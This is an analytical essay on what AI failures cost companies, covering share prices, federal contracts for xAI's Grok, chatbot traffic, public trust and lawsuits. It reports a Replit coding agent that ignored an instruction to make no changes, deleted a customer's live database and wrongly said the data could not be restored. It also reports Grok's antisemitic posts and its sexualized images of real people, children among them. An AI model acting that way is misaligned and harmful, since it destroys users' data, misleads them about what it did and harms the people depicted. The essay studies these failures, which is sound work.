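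Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had official legal consequences or appeared in the companies' accounts. The property website Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi company, Cruise. A loss the size of Zillow's would have been about a third of 1% of Alphabet's revenue in the last quarter of 2023, so a larger firm might not mention the same failure. Chincholikar and Chawla found no clear sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often, but with only seven disclosures, they were unlikely to detect such a pattern.

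Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that share prices respond less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. One explanation is that investors had already priced in the risk. If so, part of the cost of a failure comes before the failure, and an event study that covers only the days around the news will miss it.

Another explanation is that companies that disclose AI risks differ from those that don't. In the sample of 1,901 incidents, eight companies account for 87% of the incidents with a disclosed risk type. Several of them are so large that one incident would barely move their share price, whatever they had written in their filings. A comparison of incidents with and without warnings could therefore be mostly a comparison of giant companies with smaller ones.

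Oxford Law Blogs (2024) summarizes research showing that firms with more AI risk disclosures have more volatile share prices, and that option prices imply investors expect the volatility to continue. Riskier firms have more to disclose, so the disclosures themselves may not cause the volatility. The volatility does make it harder to measure how much a particular failure cost one of these firms.

### What the samples leave out

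All these studies start from failures that somebody noticed. Two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, whose monitor groups news articles about the same event. When journalists become more interested in AI, the monitor records more incidents even if the systems behave no worse. Its recent data show that incidents are getting more attention but make up a smaller share of AI news.

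Press coverage is incomplete even for events that matter to investors. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes tracking AI failures in financial markets, looked for its 20 example incidents in four well-known databases and found none.

A sample of AI failures drawn from the news makes the average loss look too large, because a fall in the share price can make a failure famous. Bard's wrong answer about a telescope would probably have been a minor story if Alphabet had not lost $100 billion in market value that day. The sample will miss similar mistakes that investors ignored. This is a more serious problem than leaving out failures nobody saw, which is reasonable when the question is about visible ones.

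An event study also needs the day investors learned the news, but an incident database may list the day the harm began or the day a reporter wrote about it. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days. A researcher who uses the wrong date will measure share prices in a week when investors learned nothing new about the incident, which makes the average loss look too small.

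The biggest gap in these studies is their coverage of private companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with American securities regulators. OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the private companies with the most. Anthropic has had a share price only since November 2026, so there are no daily returns to study for its break-ins that summer. The pooled studies therefore provide evidence mostly about large listed companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, and very little about firms whose main business is building AI models.

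Investors revalue a private firm only at its next funding round, which may be months after a scandal. By then, a new model or a jump in revenue can easily have changed the firm's value by more than the scandal did.

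## Contracts and business customers after Grok's antisemitic posts

A private AI company has no daily share price, but its contracts leave a public record, especially when the customer is a government. xAI's are unusually well documented because Grok praised Hitler just as several American agencies were deciding whether to buy it, and reporters have followed those decisions since.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

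On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", according to Maginative. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated the code behind the Grok account on X, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. During that time the account called itself "MechaHitler", after a robot Hitler in a 1992 video game. The Independent reported that it also wrote "Heil Hitler" and claimed that Jews run Hollywood. xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of July 8. The next day Musk wrote that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

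xAI apologized on July 12. It said the update had accidentally brought back obsolete instructions, among them the three lines it had identified by ablation. It had since removed the old code and rebuilt the system. The company also said that the fault was independent of the language model underneath. Musk gave a different explanation the same day. He had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, he wrote, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

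The difference matters to business customers, who buy the model and write their own instructions for it. The model a government agency bought would have had the fault if Musk was right, but not if xAI's statement was right. Both may be partly true, since the instructions could have brought out something the model learned in training. A buyer could find out only by testing the model without X's instructions.

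A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Poland's government called on the European Commission to investigate, according to heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract*. Those governments were acting as regulators, while the American government was a potential customer.

### The Pentagon award

On July 14, six days after xAI paused the bot, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

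A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend. NBC News reported that the floor was only $2 million. Federal AI contracts generally pay out far less than their maximum, at least at first. Brookings counted $7.2 billion of committed money in 2026 against potential awards of $91.8 billion, or about 8%. At that rate, xAI's award would be worth about $16 million.

The Pentagon had been preparing the awards for months, and the announcement may have been too far along to change. The award to xAI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Pentagon weighed the posts and decided they didn't matter. Glenn Parham, who worked on the plans at the Pentagon until March 2025, told NBC News that nobody had talked to xAI before he left and that its inclusion "kind of came out of nowhere". He couldn't say what happened after March.

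The Pentagon had also tested the four companies' products quickly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer. A buyer that does little testing of its own should give more weight to a product's public failures, because they are some of the best evidence it has.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the award in September, but it stayed in place. Her office noted in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) that Grok had recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and warned that switching suppliers could become difficult later.

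### Dropped, then sold for 42 cents

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's central purchasing, was less accommodating at first. It runs a schedule, a catalogue from which any agency can order, and negotiates special government-wide prices through its OneGov program. On July 14, xAI announced that it had joined the schedule (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). A special OneGov price was supposed to follow.

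Some GSA staff had doubts even before the posts. One told the magazine Wired that they kept asking "Are you sure?" and were told "we gotta have Grok". In August, GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge $1 and Google 47 cents, but it announced nothing for xAI. Wired then reported, partly from internal documents, that GSA had also prepared an agreement with xAI and removed Grok from it.

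The removal is therefore better documented than the reason for it. Two unnamed people involved in the contracts suspected that the posts were the cause, and the timing supports them. Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies during a quarrel in June, but GSA still included xAI in the papers it drew up at the end of that month. This makes the quarrel a less likely cause than the posts.

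The exclusion was short. At the end of August, Wired reported that GSA's purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, had told staff in an internal email to put Grok back on the schedule quickly because the White House wanted it there. On September 25, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. The 18-month agreement was the longest OneGov agreement for AI so far, and xAI would also supply engineers to help agencies get started.

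xAI's special price came seven weeks after OpenAI's. The lost revenue was trivial, as heise online pointed out: if 400 agencies had signed up at 42 cents, xAI would have collected $168. But AI companies offer such prices to get federal employees used to their products, so that agencies will later pay for more expensive contracts. xAI's rivals had seven extra weeks to do that, in a year when many agencies were choosing their first chatbot.

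### Permission to buy and actual use

Few agencies used Grok once it was on sale. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses, which leaves out the Pentagon. More than 400 entries named a supplier. OpenAI's models (including those inside Microsoft's Copilot) accounted for 234 of them, Google for 33, Anthropic for 26 and xAI for three.

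The posts explain at most part of this, although it looks like a much bigger penalty than a seven-week delay. The OneGov price was available for only the last three months of 2025, and many agencies already had Microsoft's software. One Pentagon source told Reuters that Grok was "just not the best model out there". The inventory is also incomplete because agencies often left the supplier's name blank.

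Better evidence of a penalty comes from officials who examined Grok's safety and kept it off USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try different models. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in February that xAI's logo was on the site but Grok wasn't. People familiar with the matter said this was largely due to safety concerns. A GSA team that tested the model reported "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning it tended to go along with harmful requests when nobody had added extra restrictions. This finding is closer to Musk's account of the July posts than to xAI's official one. Gruenbaum said on the record that GSA had reviewed Grok and would keep it on the schedule.

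Some of this distrust predated the posts. The National Security Agency concluded in a classified review in November 2024 that Grok had security problems that other models did not, and the review put off parts of the Pentagon, according to the same unnamed people. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to use Grok, partly because xAI had not done enough adversarial testing of its model. These buyers avoided Grok because of what they found in the product, and the scandal may have confirmed their opinion.

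xAI also lost a bid in April 2026 to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. What those requirements were isn't public.

The Pentagon, by contrast, agreed in February 2026 to let the military use Grok in classified systems, a defense official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). Senators objected again. A letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited the antisemitic posts and the more recent sexualized images, and Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to address the NSA's and GSA's concerns.

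By June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was crediting Grok with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). He had reason to emphasize Grok's importance, because he made the statement in a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data center, and the government wanted the judge to see the company as vital. On August 31, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for more than 3 million people (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A month later the government opened America.gov, a public chatbot that runs on Gemini and Grok (Blanco, 2026, *America.gov*).

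| Date | Buyer | Decision about Grok | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pentagon | Award of up to $200 million | Official announcement (CDAO) |
| By August 2025 | GSA | Left out of the special-price offers | Internal documents, with unnamed people on the reason (heise online) |
| September 2025 | GSA | On sale for 42 cents per agency | Official announcement (GSA) |
| February 2026 | GSA | Still missing from USAi | Visible on the site, with unnamed people on the reason (The Wall Street Journal) |
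| February 2026 | Pentagon | Deal for classified systems | Unnamed official (Axios) |
| April 2026 | Veterans Affairs | Bid rejected | One unnamed person (Reuters) |
| August 2026 | Pentagon | Available on GenAI.mil | Official announcement (Vincent) |

The table may well be missing some rejections, because agencies announce their purchases, whereas news of a rejection usually comes from an anonymous source. Even the signed contracts are hard to check. The Intercept (2026) had to sue to get more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four Pentagon awards, and many of the pages were heavily redacted.

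### How large organizations choose

A federal agency goes through several stages before its staff use a chatbot, and a scandal can matter at some stages but not others. GSA first has to list the product, which then needs a security authorization. The authorization for the government's most sensitive unclassified work outside the Pentagon is called FedRAMP High. xAI began to pursue it in the spring of 2026, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. The process involves more than 400 security controls and an outside assessment, and could take a couple of years, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. The controls are mainly about protecting data, so a chatbot that praises Hitler could still pass them all.

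Rules about model output are newer. The Trump administration wants agencies to avoid models with an ideological bias. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that Grok "absolutely" has a political agenda, and more than 30 civic groups argued that its racist and false output violated the administration's own requirements. Officials bought Grok anyway. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to a draft GSA purchasing clause, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause that autumn. Such a rule gives an agency grounds to reject a model, but officials must be willing to use it.

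Political ties probably explain much of the difference between how leaders and lower-level staff at these agencies treated Grok. Musk had run the administration's cost-cutting effort, and Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff, went to work for xAI. The White House could get Grok listed but couldn't easily make laboratory engineers prefer it.

Agencies also try to avoid depending on a single supplier. Fortune (2025) reported that GSA kept its first AI deals short to prevent one model from dominating, and the Pentagon says it wants to avoid "vendor lock". If a supplier's model misbehaves, customers with several suppliers can move their work to another model the same day without canceling anything. But a buyer that wants several suppliers also has a reason to keep a weak one, if only to bargain with the others.

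By contrast, Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems in early 2026, and defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing it would be very difficult. The Pentagon moved to replace it anyway because of a dispute over terms of use, not because Claude had misbehaved. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", a condition xAI accepted. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August, a federal judge called these actions "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent.

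A developer that restricted its model lost more business with the Pentagon than one whose model had called itself MechaHitler. The Pentagon is a single customer, acting under one administration, and a court has since ruled against it. Still, it punished a developer for caution and was willing to bear high switching costs to do so.

The money at stake is growing as the nominally priced deals expire. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that a deal that charges by use and runs through 2028 replaced OpenAI's $1 deal in September 2026. GSA now also charges agencies for USAi and handles the buying and testing in return (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, 2026). A supplier that agencies avoid will now lose real revenue. The 42-cent deal for Grok expires in March 2027, and the decision on renewing it will be a better test of the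 penalty for Grok's antisemitic posts than anything that happened in 2025.

Private companies seem to have been no keener on Grok than the civilian agencies. Netskope, a firm that monitors its corporate customers' web traffic, told Reuters that only 2 in 1,000 users at those companies used Grok, down from a peak of 5. Vineet Jain, who runs the software company Egnyte, thought the federal government's lack of interest would put off some corporate buyers because it suggests weak security. The usage figures can't show how much of the decline was due to the posts, because Grok was unpopular at work to begin with.

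### Replit and the deleted database

In the same month as Grok's posts, a failure at Replit directly harmed a customer, whereas the posts had done no direct harm to the agencies that were thinking of buying Grok. Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

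The older evidence on fraud suggests that this kind of failure should cost a firm a lot. The victim was a paying customer, the agent had disobeyed a clear instruction, and any other customer could imagine the same thing happening to them. Lemkin also described it publicly to a large audience of software buyers.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Within days the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on new code could no longer delete real data. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing anything.

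Replit's sales kept growing quickly. The company announced annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2025, the month before the deletion. In September it reported $150 million and raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. Lemkin continued to build applications with Replit.

Replit could have lost substantial sales because of the incident and still grown 50% in about three months. If the incident reduced sales by a tenth, revenue would have reached about $167 million without it, and nobody outside the company could tell. Still, customers clearly didn't leave in large numbers. Most had probably never lost any data themselves, and the product let them build in days what might otherwise have taken months. Other coding agents could make similar mistakes, so leaving Replit wouldn't have removed the risk.

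### When a buyer punishes a supplier

Whether a customer leaves therefore depends less on the harm it suffered than one might expect. Lemkin stayed with Replit after temporarily losing his data, while GSA dropped xAI without having lost anything. This is partly because GSA could leave more easily. It could omit Grok from an announcement and still offer its agencies three other leading models, while a Replit customer with a half-built application would have had to move it elsewhere or start again.

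Buyers' decisions also depend on whether they believe the supplier has fixed the cause. Replit changed the design that had allowed the deletion, and customers could see the change. xAI removed the three lines of instructions, but GSA's testers later reported that the model still gave in too easily to harmful requests. Officials who had read their report had a reason to avoid Grok long after press coverage had faded.

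Finally, the person who signs a contract is often not the person who uses the product. Senior officials wanted Grok for reasons that had little to do with its answers, so the scandal delayed their purchase by only a few weeks. Employees who could choose between several models mostly chose another one. Supplier lists can therefore understate the penalty for a failure, while usage figures can overstate it, since they also include people who chose a rival's model only because they thought it was better.

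Replit's experience is the more troubling of the two because it could discourage developers from spending on caution. If a fast, visible repair keeps most customers, a firm can release early and fix problems after they occur. That may be tolerable when the damage is to a database that the customer can restore.

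## Users and public trust

Unlike Replit's customers, users of free chatbots can switch to another in a minute, so they should be the most likely to leave quickly when a bot misbehaves. But usage figures show no large drop in users after any of the main chatbot scandals.

Most of these figures are estimates of website visits or app downloads by firms such as Similarweb, Appfigures and Sensor Tower, which don't have access to the chatbot makers' own records. Their estimates for the same app in the same month can differ by 25%. A company's own figures should be more accurate, but the company chooses which ones to publish.

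### Bing, Gemini and ChatGPT

Bing gained visitors while its chatbot was in the news for threatening people. Between the launch on February 7, 2023 and March 20, its page visits rose 15.8% while Google's fell nearly 1%, according to Similarweb data in Sriram and Mehta's *OpenAI tech gives Microsoft's Bing a boost in search battle with Google*. Downloads of the Bing app rose eightfold. Microsoft had counted 45 million chats by early March, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing just crossed 100 million daily active users*, and over half a billion by early May, so the average rose from about 1.5 million chats a day in the first month to about 8 million a day in the next two.

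This comparison can't separate the effect of the scandal from that of the chatbot's launch, because the two came within days of each other. Bing might have grown even faster if the chatbot had been polite. Over the whole year, Bing took little business from Google. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft's Bing* puts its share of the search market at 3.4% at the end of 2023, up less than a percentage point since the launch. But the number of Americans using the Bing app each month kept rising, from 3.1 million in the second quarter to 4.4 million by December, so the early users don't seem to have left.

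Traffic to Bard, Gemini's predecessor, gives a rough baseline. Bard had 330.9 million visits in January 2024, or 10.7 million a day, according to *17 Google Gemini Statistics* (2024), from the statistics blog DemandSage. Gemini's traffic peaked at about 17.5 million visits on February 22, the day Google stopped it from generating images of people. Similarweb thought some of those visitors had come to see whether the criticism was fair. By March 3 traffic had fallen by a quarter, to 13.2 million visits, though that was a Sunday, when fewer people are at work. The Decoder reported that Gemini had about 414 million visits in April, or 13.8 million a day.

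Visitors who came out of curiosity left, but Gemini still had more traffic than Bard had before the scandal. Google had also renamed Bard Gemini and changed its web address in February, which brought separate publicity. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Continued to Gain Traffic in June* (2024) cautions that the change may slightly distort the traffic figures.

There is less evidence about ChatGPT's sycophantic update. It was in wide use for only a few days at the end of April 2025, too briefly to stand out in monthly figures. In May, ChatGPT had 5.49 billion visits, more than ten times as many as Gemini, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT continues to dominate the chatbot market*. Gemini's app overtook ChatGPT's in downloads for the first time that spring, but the update probably doesn't explain this, because Gemini was already ahead for April as a whole and OpenAI released the update only on April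 24.

A survey taken soon afterwards also showed no sign of a drop in use. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries between June 5 and July 15. On average, 22% had used ChatGPT in the past week, roughly double the share in May 2024. But the two surveys were more than a year apart, so they could easily have missed a drop that lasted only a month.

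### Grok's growth in July 2025

Grok's app gained downloads and revenue in the week after Grok praised Hitler. Daily downloads on iPhones and iPads rose from 52,000 to 197,000, and daily revenue more than quadrupled to $419,000 on July 11 before settling at around $310,000, according to Appfigures estimates in MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. The revenue gain lasted through the summer. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* puts revenue after app store fees at $2.6 million in June and $6.8 million in August.

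The venture capital firm a16z found that use of Grok on phones rose nearly 40% in July. New products are a likelier cause than the antisemitic posts. According to a16z, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after it paused the bot, and added animated companions on July 14. People could see the chatbot call itself MechaHitler for free on X, whereas Grok 4 gave them a reason to pay $30 a month. MediaPost concluded that the scandal had not hurt revenue, but the figures support only the weaker claim that any loss was smaller than the gain from the new products.

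Visits to Grok's website fell 8.9% in May 2025, the month its answers repeatedly mentioned "white genocide", but the scandal may not have caused the drop. Visits to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot with no such scandal, fell 9.2% in the same month, while visits to Gemini rose 28.9%.

Changes of this size are normal in a young market, so usage figures can rule out a mass departure but not a loss large enough to make caution worthwhile. In the invented example of a developer deciding whether to be cautious, caution broke even when a failure drove away 5% of customers for good. If a scandal did that to Gemini in a month when its traffic would otherwise have grown 29%, traffic would still grow by about 22%, and nobody outside Google would notice the difference.

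### Downloads during the image scandal

The strongest evidence that scandal attracts users comes from January 2026, when people were using Grok to undress women in photographs. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, according to a Sensor Tower estimate that the Washington Post reported and AFP cited in *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Grok also entered the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's App Store for the first time, with about 7 million downloads that month, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026). On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history, though The New York Times (2026) noted that he did not mention the images.

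Curiosity explains some of this, as it did with Gemini. But while Gemini's visitors came to look at a fault, many of Grok's probably came for the pictures, which made the misbehavior part of what the product offered.

Some of the growth would have happened anyway. January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row, according to AIGazine (2026), a small website that relays Similarweb's estimates. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026. Grok had four public scandals during that year.

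Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to around 8.3 million in April, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by Social Media Today. Similarweb's ranking of chatbot apps by daily users had Grok second in January and fifth in April, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). The decline could be a delayed reaction to Grok's alignment failures, but there are two simpler explanations. X had restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users, which removed its appeal for many people. Rivals were also growing quickly, especially Claude, whose share of daily users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

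| Episode | Before | After | Source | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Page visits at launch | 15.8% more by March 20 | Sriram and Mehta | The chatbot was new |
| Gemini, February 2024 | 10.7 million visits a day in January | 13.8 million a day in April | DemandSage, The Decoder | New name and web address |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | About 11% of people used it weekly in May 2024 | 22% in June and July 2025 | Reuters Institute | More than a year of growth |
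| Grok, July 2025 | 52,000 iOS downloads a day | 197,000 a day | MediaPost | New model and companions |
| Grok, January 2026 | 47 million monthly users in December | 60 million in January | AIGazine | Three earlier months of growth |

### The French prosecutors' suspicion

In March 2026 Le Monde reported that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy over the pictures to make his companies look more valuable. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed this the next day, telling AFP that the controversy "may have been deliberately generated" to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, after xAI's merger with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The office had passed its concerns to the American authorities.

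According to Le Monde, the prosecutors read several of Musk's posts from the height of the scandal as incitements to make such pictures. He had expressed delight at Grok's ability to undress people in pictures and shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

X's French lawyer was not immediately available to comment to AFP. Musk publicly insulted the prosecutors, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *French Prosecutors Investigate AI-Generated Deepfake Scandal Involving Elon Musk's Companies* (2026). He had already called their February search of X's Paris offices a "political attack", and DW reported that the company denied any wrongdoing. In May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked investigating judges to bring preliminary charges against Musk and his companies in its wider case over X and Grok.

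The download figures fit the suspicion, but they would look the same if nobody had planned anything. Musk's posts show that he enjoyed the feature and advertised it, but not that he wanted a scandal or had the listing in mind. Such a plan would also have worked badly, since most of the extra downloads had gone by April. The idea has still spread. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote that Grok lacked guardrails partly for the sake of "market value", but those words link to Le Monde's article, so they are not separate evidence.

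### Trust in one company and trust in AI

People can think worse of a company and still use its product, so surveys may show damage that usage figures miss. The polling company Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. A brand's net trust is the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares net trust in ten AI brands in April 2025 and April 2026. xAI fell 5.5 points, the most of the ten, and OpenAI fell 2.2. Anthropic rose 1.4 points and Gemini rose 6.

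xAI's fall is what one would expect after the year it had. But the search chatbot Perplexity lost 5.4 points without calling itself MechaHitler or undressing anyone. The survey is also a poor test of Grok's reputation because it asks about xAI, and 80% of Americans had no opinion of the company. People who have heard of it are unusually hostile: 37% of them distrust it, the fifth-highest figure among 3,198 brands of all kinds.

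Gemini's rise suggests that an embarrassment doesn't have to do lasting harm to a brand. But the data on that rise start more than a year after Gemini generated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, so they can't show how much trust Google lost at the time.

If one firm's scandal makes people wary of every chatbot, trust in AI as a whole should fall. Average net trust in the ten brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, despite Grok's antisemitic posts in July, and then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Answers to a separate question about AI in general changed more sharply, with the share of Americans who don't trust it at all rising from 27% in August 2025 to 36% the following May.

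This decline had already begun when Grok's pictures appeared. Laughlin links it to news about layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Some of those are alignment failures, so several scandals together may have had a spillover effect. But two patterns suggest that American politics and worries about jobs mattered more. Democrats' net trust fell from above 12 to 7.4, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini also rose in most of the other countries surveyed, by double digits for Gemini in India and Brazil, even though people there could read about the same scandals.

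The public doesn't seem to give the AI industry much credit for fast repairs. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users within days of releasing it, but a year later only 13% of Americans agreed that AI companies respond quickly when their products cause harm.

### How people react when an algorithm errs

Psychologists had reason to expect a harsher reaction. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do in their course. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and its mistakes. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

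Chatbot users differ from the participants, who saw the errors themselves and could freely turn to a human instead. Most users only read about a chatbot's scandal, and they have already had many useful answers from it. Their alternative is usually another chatbot, and a general aversion to algorithms gives them no reason to prefer one chatbot over another. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users have similar control, since they can always rephrase the question or edit the answer.

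*When AI-based services fail* (Huang and Philp, 2020) found that people were less inclined to complain to others about bad service from an AI than from a human, and linked this to a connection people feel between themselves and the AI. This probably applies to everyday chatbot errors, such as a poor restaurant recommendation, which few people bother to post. It fits the big scandals poorly, because a visible failure is by definition one that somebody thought worth sharing. Early users of Bing's chatbot, for example, published its threats because they were funny or alarming.

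*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested spillovers more directly, in experiments that told people about a failure by an algorithm or by a person doing government work, such as handling benefits. People who heard that one algorithm had failed expected another to fail too. They generalized less from one person to another, because they saw AI systems as all much the same. Chatbot users don't seem to have reasoned this way about Grok's scandals, since trust in Grok and Gemini moved in opposite directions. Famous names and different owners may make chatbots easier to tell apart than anonymous government software. The experiments may still be a good guide to how the many people with no opinion of any particular brand react.

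### Why people use what they distrust

Americans' use of chatbots kept growing as their trust declined. Laughlin reports that 31% used them in May 2024 and 49% in April 2026. In an international survey summarized in NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report* (2026), only 20% of people trusted chatbots' answers, but the share who got news from them rose from 7% to 10% in a year.

Part of the explanation is that the distrustful people and the users are often not the same people. Nearly half of rural Americans and of those over 65 don't trust AI at all, about twice the rate among city dwellers. Half the country doesn't use chatbots, and that half could become much more hostile without costing any developer a single user. (It could still cost them votes in a legislature.)

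People who use chatbots often don't need to trust them very much. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people said AI answers in search results were fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for". Many said they checked the answers elsewhere when the subject was health or politics. They may overstate how often they check, since only a third said they regularly clicked through to the sources. People who trusted the answers clicked through more often than those who didn't, so distrust doesn't necessarily make people check.

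Americans also trust themselves more than AI companies to use AI responsibly. In a Morning Consult survey, they gave themselves a net score of +16 and the companies −14. Somebody who expects to spot a bad answer can comfortably use a chatbot from a firm they dislike. That confidence had little bearing on Grok's pictures, because the people harmed were mostly not the ones requesting them.

A user can lose trust in a chatbot without leaving it. One in five AI users has several chatbot apps, according to Apptopia data reported in Fortune, so a person might keep asking Grok for jokes but take tax return questions to Claude. xAI would still count that person as a monthly Grok user, but it would have lost the work that people are more likely to pay for.

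## Lawsuits, regulators and lost access to markets

Grok's sexualized pictures of women and children mostly depicted people other than the customers who requested them. A failure like this will cost the firm much only if courts and regulators impose the cost, as they do with pollution.

A firm that cares only about money treats a possible fine or judgment as an uncertain bill:

expected cost today = chance of having to pay × amount ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years of delay)

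In a hypothetical case, a failure does $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and a court would order full compensation. But many victims never learn who harmed them or can't afford to sue, so the firm has only a 20% chance of having to pay, and would do so after four years. At a discount rate of 10%, its expected cost is 0.2 × $1 billion ÷ 1.1⁴, or about $137 million, which is 14 cents per dollar of harm. To make the expected cost equal the harm, a court would have to award more than seven times the harm. American courts can add punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but seldom on that scale.

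### How Grok's pictures spread

Late in 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people. According to Vergnolle, they needed only a picture and a few words, and some of the resulting images showed children undressed, in sexual positions or physically hurt.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI in California on November 18, 2026. She said in the lawsuit that she had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Several accounts replied with requests for sexual versions, and Grok posted those images in the same thread, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Some of the images showed her in lingerie or without the hijab, and others showed a racial slur written on her forehead.

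She says that when she reported the pictures, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. About ten days later, the police advised her to make her account private. That would have protected her partly by shrinking her audience, so she would have borne the burden of a precaution that X had not taken. No court has tested her allegations yet.

One group of researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Vergnolle puts the number showing children at 23,000 or more. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His denial doesn't cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry, which showed people in bikinis or underwear.

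### Blocked countries and a threat from Apple

Some governments blocked Grok within days. Indonesia and Malaysia did so on the weekend of January 10, 2026, and the Philippines followed the next week. All three restored access within about a month, after xAI promised safeguards. The blocks took effect far sooner than any fine could have, but they probably cost xAI little revenue, since they were short and these are not its richest markets.

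American lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores, and Apple reportedly threatened in private to do so. Such a threat can work better than a lawsuit because an app store doesn't need to prove its case to a judge, and the developer starts losing business the day its app is removed. Grok was then among the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's store, so removal would have cut off growth that the pictures had helped to produce. Apple never carried out the threat. It earns a commission on subscriptions sold through its store, which gives it some reason to prefer that an app be fixed rather than banned.

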